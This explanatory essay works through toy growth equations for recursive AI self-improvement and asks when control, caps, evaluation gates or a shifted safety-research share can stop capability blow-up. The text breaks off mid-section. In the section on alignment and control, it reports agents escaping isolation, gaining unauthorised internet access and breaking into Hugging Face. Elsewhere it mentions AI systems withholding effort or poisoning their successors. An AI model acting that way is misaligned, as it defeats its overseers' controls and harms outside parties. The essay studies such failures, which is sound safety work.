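# Control strength against self-improvement rate in simple models of AI growth

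## What does it mean for control to offset self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of that work. A small family of mathematical models describes this loop with two main parameters. One sets how fast capability feeds back into further capability. The other represents alignment, oversight or control, and the modeller asks how large it must be to hold the growth in check. These are toy models, simplified to show how a mechanism works rather than to predict dates or quantities.

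The loop already runs in part. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the AI company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent to 26 percent in the months up to August 2026. It is unsettled whether such a loop could speed up AI progress with no growth in hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and list four frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps, such as training runs, take time.

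### Growth that depends on its own level

Let A stand for capability, a single number for how much an AI system, or the research system around it, can do. Most of the models start from this equation:

dA/dt = gA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability, A, rises. The improvement coefficient g sets that speed at a given level of capability, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on that level. The speed is constant when p = 0, while doubling A doubles it when p = 1 and quadruples it when p = 2.

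In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) sorts the solutions by the exponent p. When p is between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially; p = 0.5, for example, gives quadratic growth. When p is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called finite-time blow-up.

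The date follows from dividing both sides by A^p and integrating. For a starting level A₀ and any p other than 1,

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

For p above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and A goes to infinity at time T = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)g). With the table's values of A₀ = 1 and g = 0.1 per month, this happens at month 20 for p = 1.5.

| Month | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
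| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | blow-up |

After five months the columns are still close together. Someone with noisy data could easily mistake one for another, even though they end very differently.

Doubling g makes everything in the table happen in half the time, so the blow-up moves from month 20 to month 10, but each column keeps its type of growth. Only a change in p moves a system from one regime to another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which improvements feed back after a delay. In that model, more compute, money or researcher effort can speed up growth without changing whether the loop sustains itself. Rapid growth is therefore poor evidence of a runaway loop.

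Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use an equation from the economics of research to suggest what p might be. Its constant λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues discuss the question in terms of r. Their central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give p = 1.39. If capability starts out growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, blow-up comes after 16.65 months. The first doubling then takes only 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, blow-up comes after 19 months. Li and colleagues say these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

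Using a blow-up equation doesn't require believing that growth will reach infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and reads the infinity as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before the blow-up date. Similarly, exponential growth in biology describes the start of many processes that later level off. A blow-up equation could still fit a large range of capabilities before some limit takes hold.

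### From Good's machine to growth equations

The verbal argument predates the recent models by six decades. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso is a rough early version of a safety parameter. It bears on whether the explosion goes well for people, but nothing in Good's argument makes a docile machine slower to improve.

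Good did not give a growth equation for the intelligence explosion. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff gave one in 1985, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil followed around the turn of the century. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking how much more cognitive ability a system gains by reinvesting the ability it has.

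In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as optimisation power, the design effort going into the system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort that each further unit of improvement requires. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the cases in which the system itself supplies nearly all the effort, so that optimisation power is proportional to A. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. Recalcitrance that falls as 1/A gives p = 2 and a blow-up, while recalcitrance that rises in proportion to A cancels the extra effort and gives linear growth. Bostrom's ratio is thus another form of the equation above. It has no safety term, but control could enter through either part of the ratio, since people could withhold effort from the system or make each improvement harder to obtain.

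The computer scientist Aaron Roth later built an even simpler toy model to test how fast a takeoff could be. Research accumulates at a rate proportional to the system's intelligence, and intelligence is some function of the accumulated research. Growth is exponential if intelligence equals research, but only linear if intelligence is the square root of research. More generally, if intelligence equals research to the power a, differentiating gives the standard equation with p = 2 − 1/a, so any a below 1 puts the system in the slow regime. Roth concluded that an intelligence explosion depends on AI research having no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

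That conclusion depends heavily on how one counts a unit of research. If each unit raises intelligence by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, as many engineering improvements do, then intelligence is an exponential function of research, p becomes 2, and Roth's loop blows up. Roth's model is therefore less conclusive about AI than it first appears, but it does isolate the assumption that people need to debate.

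### Alignment and control

Alignment concerns what a system is disposed to do, while control concerns what it is able or allowed to do. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith makes much the same distinction between work on AI systems' motivations and work on the options open to them.

An incident from July 2026 involved failures of both control and alignment. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The isolation was a control measure, and it failed. The agents also went beyond their assigned scope, which was a failure of alignment. Either tighter isolation or better dispositions in the agents might have been enough on its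 own to keep them contained.

Toy models rarely separate the two. Li and colleagues use a single variable S for oversight capability, which they define as "alignment, control, monitoring". In this terminology, S is safety capability, the accumulated ability to align, monitor and restrain AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a broader aggregate, the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They point out that when safeguards improve elsewhere, a single score can hide the lack of one in a critical place. They also distinguish a system's ability to do something harmful from its propensity to do it, since testing the ability reveals little about the propensity.

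Representing control with a single number is a reasonable simplification for some purposes. It becomes a problem when the modeller has to decide what the number affects, because restrictions and good dispositions affect different things.

### Four things a safety parameter can offset

Carlsmith describes AI development as a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up work on capability, and in the other, safe access to capable AI speeds up work on safety. The safety loop can secure the capability loop by outpacing it or by restraining it. These are two different meanings of "offset", and the models contain at least two more.

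Restraint means that the safety parameter reduces the growth of capability. The simplest version is dA/dt = gA − uA, where u is control strength. Whether such a term stops growth depends on its exact form. If u represents restrictions, such as a cap on the compute that automated researchers may use, the subtraction is plausible. If u represents alignment, the same equation implies that better-aligned systems improve more slowly, and there is no general reason to accept that. For example, if a company intends to build a stronger successor quickly, an AI system that does what its developers intend will work on that successor at full speed.

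Alignment can slow growth indirectly. Developers may spend effort on it that would otherwise have gone into capability, or hold back each new model until they finish testing it. An aligned system may also stop when they ask it to. These mechanisms belong in different parts of the equation. Diverting effort reduces an input, testing adds a delay, and compliance has no effect until somebody gives the order. A modeller who subtracts alignment directly from growth should explain which of these mechanisms, or what other one, justifies doing so.

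The sign can even be reversed, so that a misaligned system improves more slowly than an obedient one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described such a case when he remarked that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a much better one. He thought people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

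Safety work can also offset the share of AI work that is uncooperative. When AI systems do most of the research, some of them might withhold effort or tamper with results, and Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Alignment reduces that share, which may also speed up capability research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of AI research labour is useless because the systems are withholding effort. With λ = 1.40, capability research runs at 0.8^1.4, or about 73 percent, of its possible speed. Better alignment that recovered the lost labour would make research about 37 percent faster. Poisoned successors are worse than wasted labour because the damage can carry over from one generation to the next.

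Control outpaces capability when it narrows the gap between capability (A) and safety (S). Measuring that gap as A − S requires a common scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not supply one. The direction of the gap also doesn't determine whether a system is safe, because the margin may still be adequate as the gap widens, and safeguards that were never good enough may remain inadequate as it narrows. Some models use the ratio S/A instead, which avoids the subtraction but still requires a judgment about what ratio would be adequate.

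Slowing capability growth does not guarantee that safety keeps pace with it. Li and colleagues construct a case in which a lab moves an ever larger share of its AI labour from capability to oversight, just fast enough to turn a singularity into exponential growth. Capability (A) and safety (S) both start at 1. When A reaches 100, 90 percent of the labour is on oversight and S is about 12.8. When A reaches 10,000, the share is 99 percent and S is about 140. The ratio of safety to capability therefore falls from 1 to 0.13 and then to 0.014. Oversight falls further behind even though the diversion removes the singularity, because the assumed returns to oversight research are too weak.

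The remaining target is the hazard, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) divides it into a part that comes from having systems at a given capability level and a part that comes from rapid jumps in capability. A pause in development removes the hazard from rapid jumps, but the hazard from existing systems continues even at zero growth, falling as safety knowledge accumulates.

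Risk can also fall while growth stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a lab that puts half its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If the lab raises the safety share to 20 percent by cutting the customers' share from 45 percent to 30, it still reaches every capability level on the same date, because capability research keeps its half. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research at the usual share multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36, and quadrupling the share makes safety learning 1.5 times as fast. Applied to this lab, those assumptions imply that a year at the higher share would multiply the hazard by about 0.21, leaving it roughly 40 percent lower than a year at the usual share would.

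## When does a control term stop growth in a single equation?

Restraint, in which control acts on the growth of capability, is the easiest kind of offset to analyse because it needs only the equation dA/dt = gA^p and one extra parameter. A modeller can subtract control from growth, divide growth by it, use it to lower the exponent p, or use it to set a ceiling on capability. Each is a reasonable way to model stronger control as slower growth, but whether control can prevent a blow-up depends on which one the modeller chooses.

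For comparison, a single example uses g = 0.5 a year, p = 1.5, and a starting capability of either 1 or 3. These values are invented for easy arithmetic.

### Subtracting control from growth

The subtractive equation is

dA/dt = gA^p − uA

Here control strength u is a rate, so u = 0.8 a year means that control removes capability at a rate of 80 percent of its current level per year. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, gA^(p−1) − u. Control affects the growth regimes that Ord distinguishes differently because the first term behaves differently in each.

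When p = 1, the first term is g, and capability grows exponentially at the rate g − u. The threshold is therefore u = g. Control above that value makes capability shrink, and control below it only slows growth. This is the only case in which comparing two fixed rates is enough to determine whether control stops growth.

When p is below 1, the first term falls as capability rises, and it equals u when capability is (g/u)^(1/(1−p)). Capability grows below that level and shrinks above it, so it settles there. Any positive u therefore stops growth eventually, though perhaps only at a very high level. With p = 0.5 and g = 0.5, capability settles at 4 when u = 0.25 and at 100 when u = 0.05.

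When p is above 1, the first term rises with capability. It equals u at the level (u/g)^(1/(p−1)), but now capability shrinks below that level and grows above it. The level is unstable. A system exactly on it would stay there, but any small disturbance would send it towards decay or blow-up. No value of u stops growth from every starting point, because capability that starts above this level keeps growing.

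In the example, with u = 0.8, the unstable level is (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56. The substitution w = A^(−0.5) makes the equation easy to solve. Differentiating w gives dw/dt = −0.5A^(−1.5) × dA/dt, and inserting the growth equation turns this into

dw/dt = 0.4w − 0.25 = 0.4(w − 0.625)

The solution is w(t) = 0.625 + (w₀ − 0.625)e^(0.4t), where w₀ is the starting value of w. Capability is 1/w², so it becomes infinite if w reaches zero.

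If A starts at 1, then w₀ = 1, which is above 0.625, so w rises without limit and capability decays to 0.71 after one year and 0.09 after five. If A starts at 3, then w₀ = 0.577, which is below 0.625, so w falls. It reaches zero when e^(0.4t) = 0.625/0.0476 ≈ 13.1, so t = ln(13.1)/0.4 ≈ 6.4 years.

Without control, w falls at a constant 0.25 a year, so blow-up comes after 0.577/0.25, or about 2.3 years. If control halves growth, the fall slows to 0.125 a year, which delays blow-up to about 4.6 years.

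| Year | No control | Growth halved | Subtraction, u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 167 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | blow-up at 2.3 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 4 | – | 167 | 6.6 |
| 5 | – | blow-up at 4.6 | 13 |
| 6 | – | – | 100 |
| 7 | – | – | blow-up at 6.4 |

In the last column, the system starts above the unstable level, so capability eventually blows up, even though control appears to work for the first two years. Capability rises by about 9 percent in the first year, when it would have tripled without control. Close to the unstable level, it is hard to tell from early data which side the system is on. Capability decays if it starts at 2.5 but blows up after about 12 years if it starts at 2.6.

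Rearranging the threshold shows that u must exceed gA^(p−1) to reverse growth at capability A. In the example, u must exceed 0.5 at a capability of 1, 0.87 at 3, and 1.53 at 9.3. An uncontrolled system grows from 3 to 9.3 in one year, so the timing of control can matter as much as its strength. An uncontrolled system that starts at 1 passes 2.56 after 1.5 years, and control of 0.8 reverses its growth only if it begins before then.

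The control term in this equation removes capability, but few real measures do. Most slow new gains. A trained model keeps its skills when its developer has to commission an audit, and researchers still know a training method after a regulator limits their compute. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the increasing difficulty of research can end a period of self-amplification, but it "does not undo" the capability already gained. The same is true of most restrictions, so a review board would not cause the decay from 1 to 0.09 in the example.

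Hardware does break, staff do leave, and a government could order companies to withdraw models. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the subtractive form for capital, where reinvestment adds to the stock and depreciation removes a fixed proportion of it each year. The form suits capital better than capability. A one-off seizure of equipment changes the starting point but not the equation. If a seizure cut capability from 3 to 1.5 and no control followed, blow-up would come 3.3 years after the seizure instead of 2.3.

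A modeller can fix the equation by setting growth to zero whenever the subtraction would make it negative. Capability that starts at 1 then stays at 1 instead of decaying, while capability that starts at 3 still becomes infinite after 6.4 years. The unstable level remains. The assumption that the control term grows in proportion to capability is still doubtful. Under that assumption, the term removes 0.8 units a year when A is 1 and 80 when A is 100.

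### Dividing growth

The alternative that best matches an ordinary slowdown is

dA/dt = gA^p/(1 + u)

In this equation u has no units, so u = 0.8 here is not comparable to u = 0.8 a year in the subtractive equation. Dividing by 1 + u has the same effect as lowering g. Reaching any given level takes 1 + u times as long, but the type of growth stays the same. The halved column in the table corresponds to u = 1.

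No finite u therefore prevents a blow-up when p is above 1. Postponing the example's blow-up from 2.3 years to 23 would require research to run at a tenth of its normal speed for the whole period. Paperwork, smaller compute budgets and slower approvals all plausibly slow research in this way, and the value of the resulting delay depends on how people use it.

### The Osgood condition

A general test explains why subtraction and division behave so differently. Suppose capability follows dA/dt = F(A), where F is positive at every level from the starting point upwards. The system takes a time dA/F(A) to cross the small step from A to A + dA. Adding up all the steps gives the time to reach infinity:

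T = ∫ dA/F(A), from A₀ to infinity

Capability blows up exactly when this integral is finite. Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition, and Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states it in this form. For a start at 3, the integrals for p = 1.5 and p = 1 are

∫ dA/(0.5A^1.5) = 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 years

∫ dA/(0.5A) = 2(ln ∞ − ln 3) = ∞

In the first case, going from 100 to infinity takes only 0.4 years. In the second, every doubling takes the same 1.4 years, so the level never reaches infinity in finite time.

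Whether the integral is finite depends only on how F behaves at very high capability. Dividing growth by a constant multiplies the integral by that constant, so a finite integral stays finite. In the example, a subtracted brake becomes negligible at high capability. When A is 100, growth is 500 a year and the brake removes 80. When A is 10,000, growth is 500,000 and the brake removes 8,000. The brake can therefore prevent a blow-up only by keeping capability from getting that high, which it does when A is below 2.56, because F is negative there.

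The Osgood condition is also more exact than the rule that p must exceed 1. If F(A) = 0.5A ln A, growth is more than proportional to capability, but the integral is infinite, so capability does not blow up. If F(A) = 0.5A(ln A)², the integral from A = 3 is 1.8 years, so capability blows up after that time. The difference in outcome depends on how the two laws behave at capability levels nobody has observed.

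Control may also tighten over time. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) covers growth laws with a multiplier that changes over time. A blow-up then occurs only if the multiplier, added up over all future time, exceeds the Osgood integral. In the example the integral is 2.3 years, so a blow-up occurs only if the throttle allows, in total, the equivalent of more than 2.3 years of full-speed research.

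Suppose that after t years the throttle leaves a fraction 1/(1 + t) of normal speed. Research runs at half speed after one year and at a tenth after nine, but the total research time this allows, measured in full-speed years, is infinite, so capability still blows up after about 9.1 years. If the throttle leaves e^(−0.5t) instead, the total is two full-speed years, and capability settles at 167, the level it would have reached in two years without control. The critical rate of tightening for this second kind of throttle is about 0.43 a year. If it tightens more slowly, capability still blows up, however strict the throttle would eventually become.

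### Lowering the exponent

Control can also reduce the exponent, as in dA/dt = gA^(p−u). This prevents the blow-up if p − u is at most 1, which in the example requires u of at least 0.5. Unlike the subtractive threshold, this threshold does not depend on the starting capability. Capability still grows when the blow-up is prevented. From a starting capability of 3, an exponent of 1.2 gives a blow-up after 8.0 years, while exponents of 1 and 0.8 give capabilities of 445 and 57 after ten years.

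To lower the exponent, a measure must have a stronger effect as capability increases. For instance, a divisor proportional to the square root of A reduces p from 1.5 to 1. The research equation p = 1 + λ − β suggests where such a measure could act. The returns to research effort, λ, appear in the exponent because AI research labour is assumed to grow in proportion to capability. If people did all the research with constant staff and tools, λ would drop out and p would be 1 − β. With the estimate β = 1.01, p would be about zero and capability would grow roughly linearly.

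In an intermediate case, effective research labour grows only as A^s, so p = 1 + sλ − β. With λ = 1.40, the exponent p falls to 1 when s is about 0.72. A rule that people must carry out certain research steps might have this effect, since those steps would increasingly limit the pace of research as the automated steps got faster. Moving an ever larger share of research effort from capability to safety can also lower the exponent.

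*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a parameter, "operational closure", that plays the same role as s. It is the fraction of the potential gain from AI research that survives evaluation and integration and reaches the next system. The model measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If we convert this measure to A, ignore the model's delay and hold its coefficients constant, the exponent becomes 1 + (closure × feedback strength) − (rate at which research gets harder). A review process that lowers closure can therefore move the system out of the self-amplifying regime, but slowing research by the same percentage would not.

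An evaluation gate is a test that a system must pass before development continues. It belongs in the equation's divisor if it slows all research by the same factor, and in the exponent if it weakens the effect of each gain on later research. Either effect could reduce progress by thirty percent, so that figure alone doesn't determine where the gate belongs.

A gate can also impose a waiting period, which none of the four placements captures. Suppose every improvement must be tested for a fixed time τ (tau) before researchers can use it, so today's growth depends on capability at time t − τ. A blow-up is then impossible for any p. Within each period of length τ, the speed of growth depends only on earlier, finite levels, so capability is still finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to the next. With a six-month wait and a capability that has stood at 3 for the previous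 six months, the example reaches 6.0 after a year instead of 9.3.

The wait no longer prevents blow-up if some improvements can skip it. Ichida analyses an equation in which growth depends on an average of past levels, weighted most heavily towards the most recent. The equation blows up for every p above 1, however long the average lag. An enforced minimum testing period can therefore prevent blow-up when an average lag of the same length would not. Even with the minimum, growth eventually becomes far faster than exponential, so preventing blow-up may make little practical difference.

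### A hard cap

Under a cap, capability grows at rate gA^p until it reaches a maximum level, A_max, and then growth is set to zero. If the cap holds, g and p affect when capability reaches A_max but not its final level. The example, which starts at 3 with a cap of 10, reaches the cap after about a year and stays there. The equation assumes that somebody can bring growth to zero, which is the hardest part.

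For capability to stay at or below a cap A_max, net growth at A_max must be zero or negative. This applies a general condition used in control engineering. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) traces the condition to the mathematician Nagumo, who in the 1940s worked out when a dynamical system stays inside a given set.

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives a simple case in which the condition fails. The growth rate equals the current level plus a control input between −1 and 1, and the cap is 2. At the cap, natural growth is 2 and the strongest brake is −1, so the level still rises at a rate of at least 1. With full braking, growth is zero at a level of 1, so the controller can keep the system under the cap only if it starts at or below 1. If it starts at 1.5, it crosses the cap after ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time, even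 with full braking from the start.

The running example has the same problem. At a capability of 10, growth is 15.8 a year, and a brake of 0.8A removes only 8. The highest cap this brake can hold is 2.56, which is also the unstable level.

A sensible controller starts slowing growth before it reaches the cap. To prove that a system never enters an unsafe region, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function that measures the distance to that region. *Control Barrier Functions* explains that early conditions on these functions were too strict because they kept the system from moving any closer to the boundary. A lab under such a rule could never improve its systems, even if they were far below the cap.

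The later version lets the system approach the boundary, but the maximum speed falls as the remaining distance shrinks. For capability, the rule could limit growth to k(A_max − A). With a cap of 10 and k = 1 a year, this rule starts to restrict growth when A is about 4.8. At a capability of 9 it allows growth of 1 a year where the natural speed is 13.5, so the controller has to suppress 93 percent of growth well before the cap. Finding a rule that the controller can always obey is hard in general. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls verifying this property "notoriously challenging", especially when the limits on control are tight.

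The engineering results also assume favourable conditions. In Agrawal and Panagou's work, the equations of motion are known and the controller can observe the system's state. Their test problems are a car following another car and a spacecraft rendezvous. The equations for both come from physics, but nobody has comparable equations for AI research.

Capability may keep rising even when hardware is capped. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the available infrastructure limits how capable a system people can deploy, but algorithmic progress can reduce the compute that a given capability needs. The limit may also take effect late. The paper compares scenarios with two capability milestones, and infrastructure with twice the capacity needed for the first milestone delays only the second.

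### Power caps, throttles and evaluation gates

Jafari and colleagues apply the Osgood condition and the language of barrier certificates to AI development. Their controller can limit a facility's power, throttle jobs, change the training batch size or learning rate, restrict incoming data, or close an evaluation gate. Each setting has a permitted range and a limit on how fast it can change. The controller observes power, temperature, bandwidth, compute use and benchmark results.

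In this model, the ceiling on growth is the product of two factors. One depends only on capability, and the other is a service rate set by whichever of power, input/output bandwidth and memory bandwidth is scarcest. The power ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, a gigawatt of usable power allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. Multiplying that rate by the most capability that one erased bit could add gives a maximum service rate. If the capability factor has an infinite Osgood integral, a finite service rate prevents capability from becoming infinite at any finite date.

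The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the capability factor. If that factor is A^1.5, a power cap acts only as a divisor and postpones the blow-up. The ceiling also assumes that the capability gained per bit has a fixed maximum, but self-improving software is supposed to raise this gain by getting more out of the same computation. If the gain rises with A, the increase belongs in the capability factor and can make the Osgood integral finite. We can therefore rely on a power cap to prevent blow-up only if we already know that software feedback is weak enough.

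Their theorem says that if growth is at least a constant times A^p, with p above 1, at every level above some threshold, then capability blows up even from a start below the threshold. The subtractive example is a counterexample. Its growth exceeds 0.24A^1.5 at every level above 10, yet capability that starts at 1 decays. The theorem needs the further premise that capability reaches the threshold. When a subtractive control works, it does so by keeping capability below that threshold.

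The main control theorem assumes that some permitted policy keeps growth below a function of capability with an infinite Osgood integral, and concludes that no blow-up occurs. This is correct, but it leaves open whether any combination of power caps and throttles is such a policy. The evaluation gate is listed as a control but has no equation of its own, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish a gate that stops development from one that delays it by a week.

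Ruling out a blow-up is also a weaker result than keeping capability below a cap. Jafari and colleagues add that capability stays bounded when the function limiting its growth is bounded, but this does not follow. If dA/dt = 1, the growth rate is bounded, but capability still rises without limit.

Growth in the resources behind the service rate can also make capability infinite. In one of the paper's case studies, capital grows so fast that it becomes infinite at a finite date, and so does compute. Under the paper's equations, the multiplier on growth adds up to infinity by that date, so capability becomes infinite too, even if its own exponent is at most 1. The paper incorrectly concludes that capability stays finite in that case. Elsewhere in the paper, limits on borrowing keep capital growth exponential at most, which avoids the problem.

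The introduction promises barrier certificates that keep capability below a fixed cap, but the paper doesn't construct them. Any such certificate would have to meet Nagumo's condition. At the cap, at least one permitted setting must bring growth to zero or below, and the controller must be able to adjust fast enough to reach that setting in time. A power cap that leaves enough electricity for some research does not meet this condition, but a gate that stops all further development does, provided that no research continues outside its reach.

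Even if a gate can stop development completely, how well it limits capability depends on how often people test. In the running example, without other controls, a system that passes a test just below a capability of 10 reaches about 15.5 three months later. To keep capability under 10, the gate would have to close at a capability of about 7.0 with quarterly tests, or about 8.8 with monthly tests.

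## What happens when research effort is divided between capability and safety?

The controls in single-equation models only hold capability back. When a developer moves researchers from capability to safety, capability research slows and safety research speeds up. A model of this choice needs research effort as an explicit variable and a second equation for what the diverted effort produces.

### The idea production function

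Economists who study growth already had a suitable equation. Their idea production function gives the speed of technological progress as

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)E^λ

In models of AI growth, A is capability, or more narrowly the quality of AI software. E is effective research effort, such as the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity, and c is a constant. As before, λ measures the returns to effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling effort doubles the speed of progress when λ = 1, but has a smaller effect when λ is below 1, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing the equation by A gives a proportional growth rate of cA^(−β)E^λ. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β.

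Li and colleagues trace the equation to economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which steady growth requires an ever larger research effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb later looked for this pattern in particular industries, and New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* reviews their findings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but the effective number of researchers behind that pace has grown nearly twentyfold since 1971. Research on corn and soybeans grew at least sixfold without making yields grow faster. Cotton and wheat fit the pattern less well, since their yields grew steadily through long periods when research effort hardly changed.

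The chip figures also illustrate the returns ratio r = λ/β. For growth to stay steady, E^λ must rise in proportion to A^β, so each doubling of effort goes with r doublings of A. Over about four decades, transistor counts doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts r at roughly 5. So r was far above 1 even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip progress did not become explosive, because people did the research and effort grew only as fast as companies hired them.

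Chan and colleagues consider what happens when full automation removes that limit. E then equals kA for some constant k, which gives the growth exponent 1 + λ − β and the blow-up condition, r above 1, described earlier. AI companies have not yet fully automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference.

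The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is unusually high. It implies that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. λ also determines how much capability research slows when some of the workforce leaves.

### A constant safety share

Suppose a developer gives a fixed share θ (theta) of its automated workforce to safety. Capability research keeps the remaining 1 − θ, so

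dA/dt = cA^(1−β)((1−θ)kA)^λ

The share multiplies growth by a constant factor, (1−θ)^λ, so, like a divisor on growth, it stretches every date by (1−θ)^(−λ) without changing the growth exponent. The table applies this stretch factor to the illustrative blow-up date of 16.65 months that Li and colleagues calculate from the central estimates.

| Safety share | Speed of capability research | Blow-up |
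|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.65 months |
| 5% | 93% | 17.9 months |
| 20% | 73% | 22.8 months |
| 50% | 38% | 44 months |
| 80% | 11% | 13 years |
| 90% | 4% | 35 years |

The delays are long partly because λ is above 1. If λ were 1 and the date without diversion were the same, giving half the effort to safety would postpone blow-up to 33 months instead of 44.

The first row assumes that nobody does any safety research. A growth rate observed at a real company already reflects its existing safety share, so only an increase in the share adds delay. If the 16.65 months already reflected a 5 percent share, raising the share to 20 percent would multiply the time to blow-up by (0.95/0.80)^1.4, or 1.27, bringing it to 21 months.

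A developer that starts late also loses most of the delay. Without diversion, the time left before blow-up shrinks in proportion to A^(−0.39). Putting half its effort into safety from the beginning delays blow-up by 27 months. If the developer waits until capability has grown tenfold, which takes about 10 months, only 6.8 months remain. Diverting half its effort at that point extends the remaining time to 17.9 months, a delay of 11 months. After a thousandfold increase, the delay is less than two months.

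This calculation divides only labour, but researchers also need compute to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute. If it substitutes poorly, moving half the AI researchers to safety while leaving all the compute with capability research would slow capability progress very little, and the new safety researchers could run few experiments. In that case, θ should describe the division of compute.

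### A share that rises with capability

To change the growth exponent, the safety share has to keep rising. Li and colleagues analyse a rule under which capability research retains a share

1 − θ(A) = (A/A₀)^(−γ)

where A₀ is the starting capability and γ (gamma) sets how quickly the retained share falls. Capability research then has labour proportional to A^(1−γ), and the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ(1−γ) − β. Blow-up requires this to exceed 1, which happens exactly when γ is below 1 − 1/r. At that threshold growth is exponential, and above it growth is polynomial.

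With the central estimates, the threshold is γ = 0.279. The developer has to divert 18 percent of its workforce when capability has doubled, 47 percent at ten times the starting level, 72 percent at a hundred times and 85 percent at a thousand times.

Capability research still expands under this rule. At a thousand times the starting capability, the workforce is a thousand times larger, so the roughly 15 percent that remains on capability is about 146 times the original workforce. That is just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research and keep the proportional growth rate constant.

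The rule works only while the share keeps rising. Suppose the developer follows it but caps the share at 90 percent. The share reaches that cap after about 54 months, when capability is roughly 3,900 times its starting level. From then on the share is constant, and blow-up follows 16.65 months later, so the rule has postponed it to month 70. This final wait is the same as the wait at the start because capability is again growing at its initial proportional rate and the original exponent applies.

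The required schedule also depends on r, for which Chan and colleagues cite one estimate with a 90 percent credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. At the lower end, capability does not blow up even if no effort is diverted. At the upper end, the threshold is γ = 0.522, so preventing a blow-up requires diverting 70 percent of research effort to safety at ten times the starting capability and 97 percent at a thousand times. If r were that high, a developer that followed the central schedule would slow capability growth but still face a blow-up.

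### The race between capability and safety

The equations so far describe only what diversion takes away from capability research. For what it adds to safety, Li and colleagues give safety capability, S, its own idea production function:

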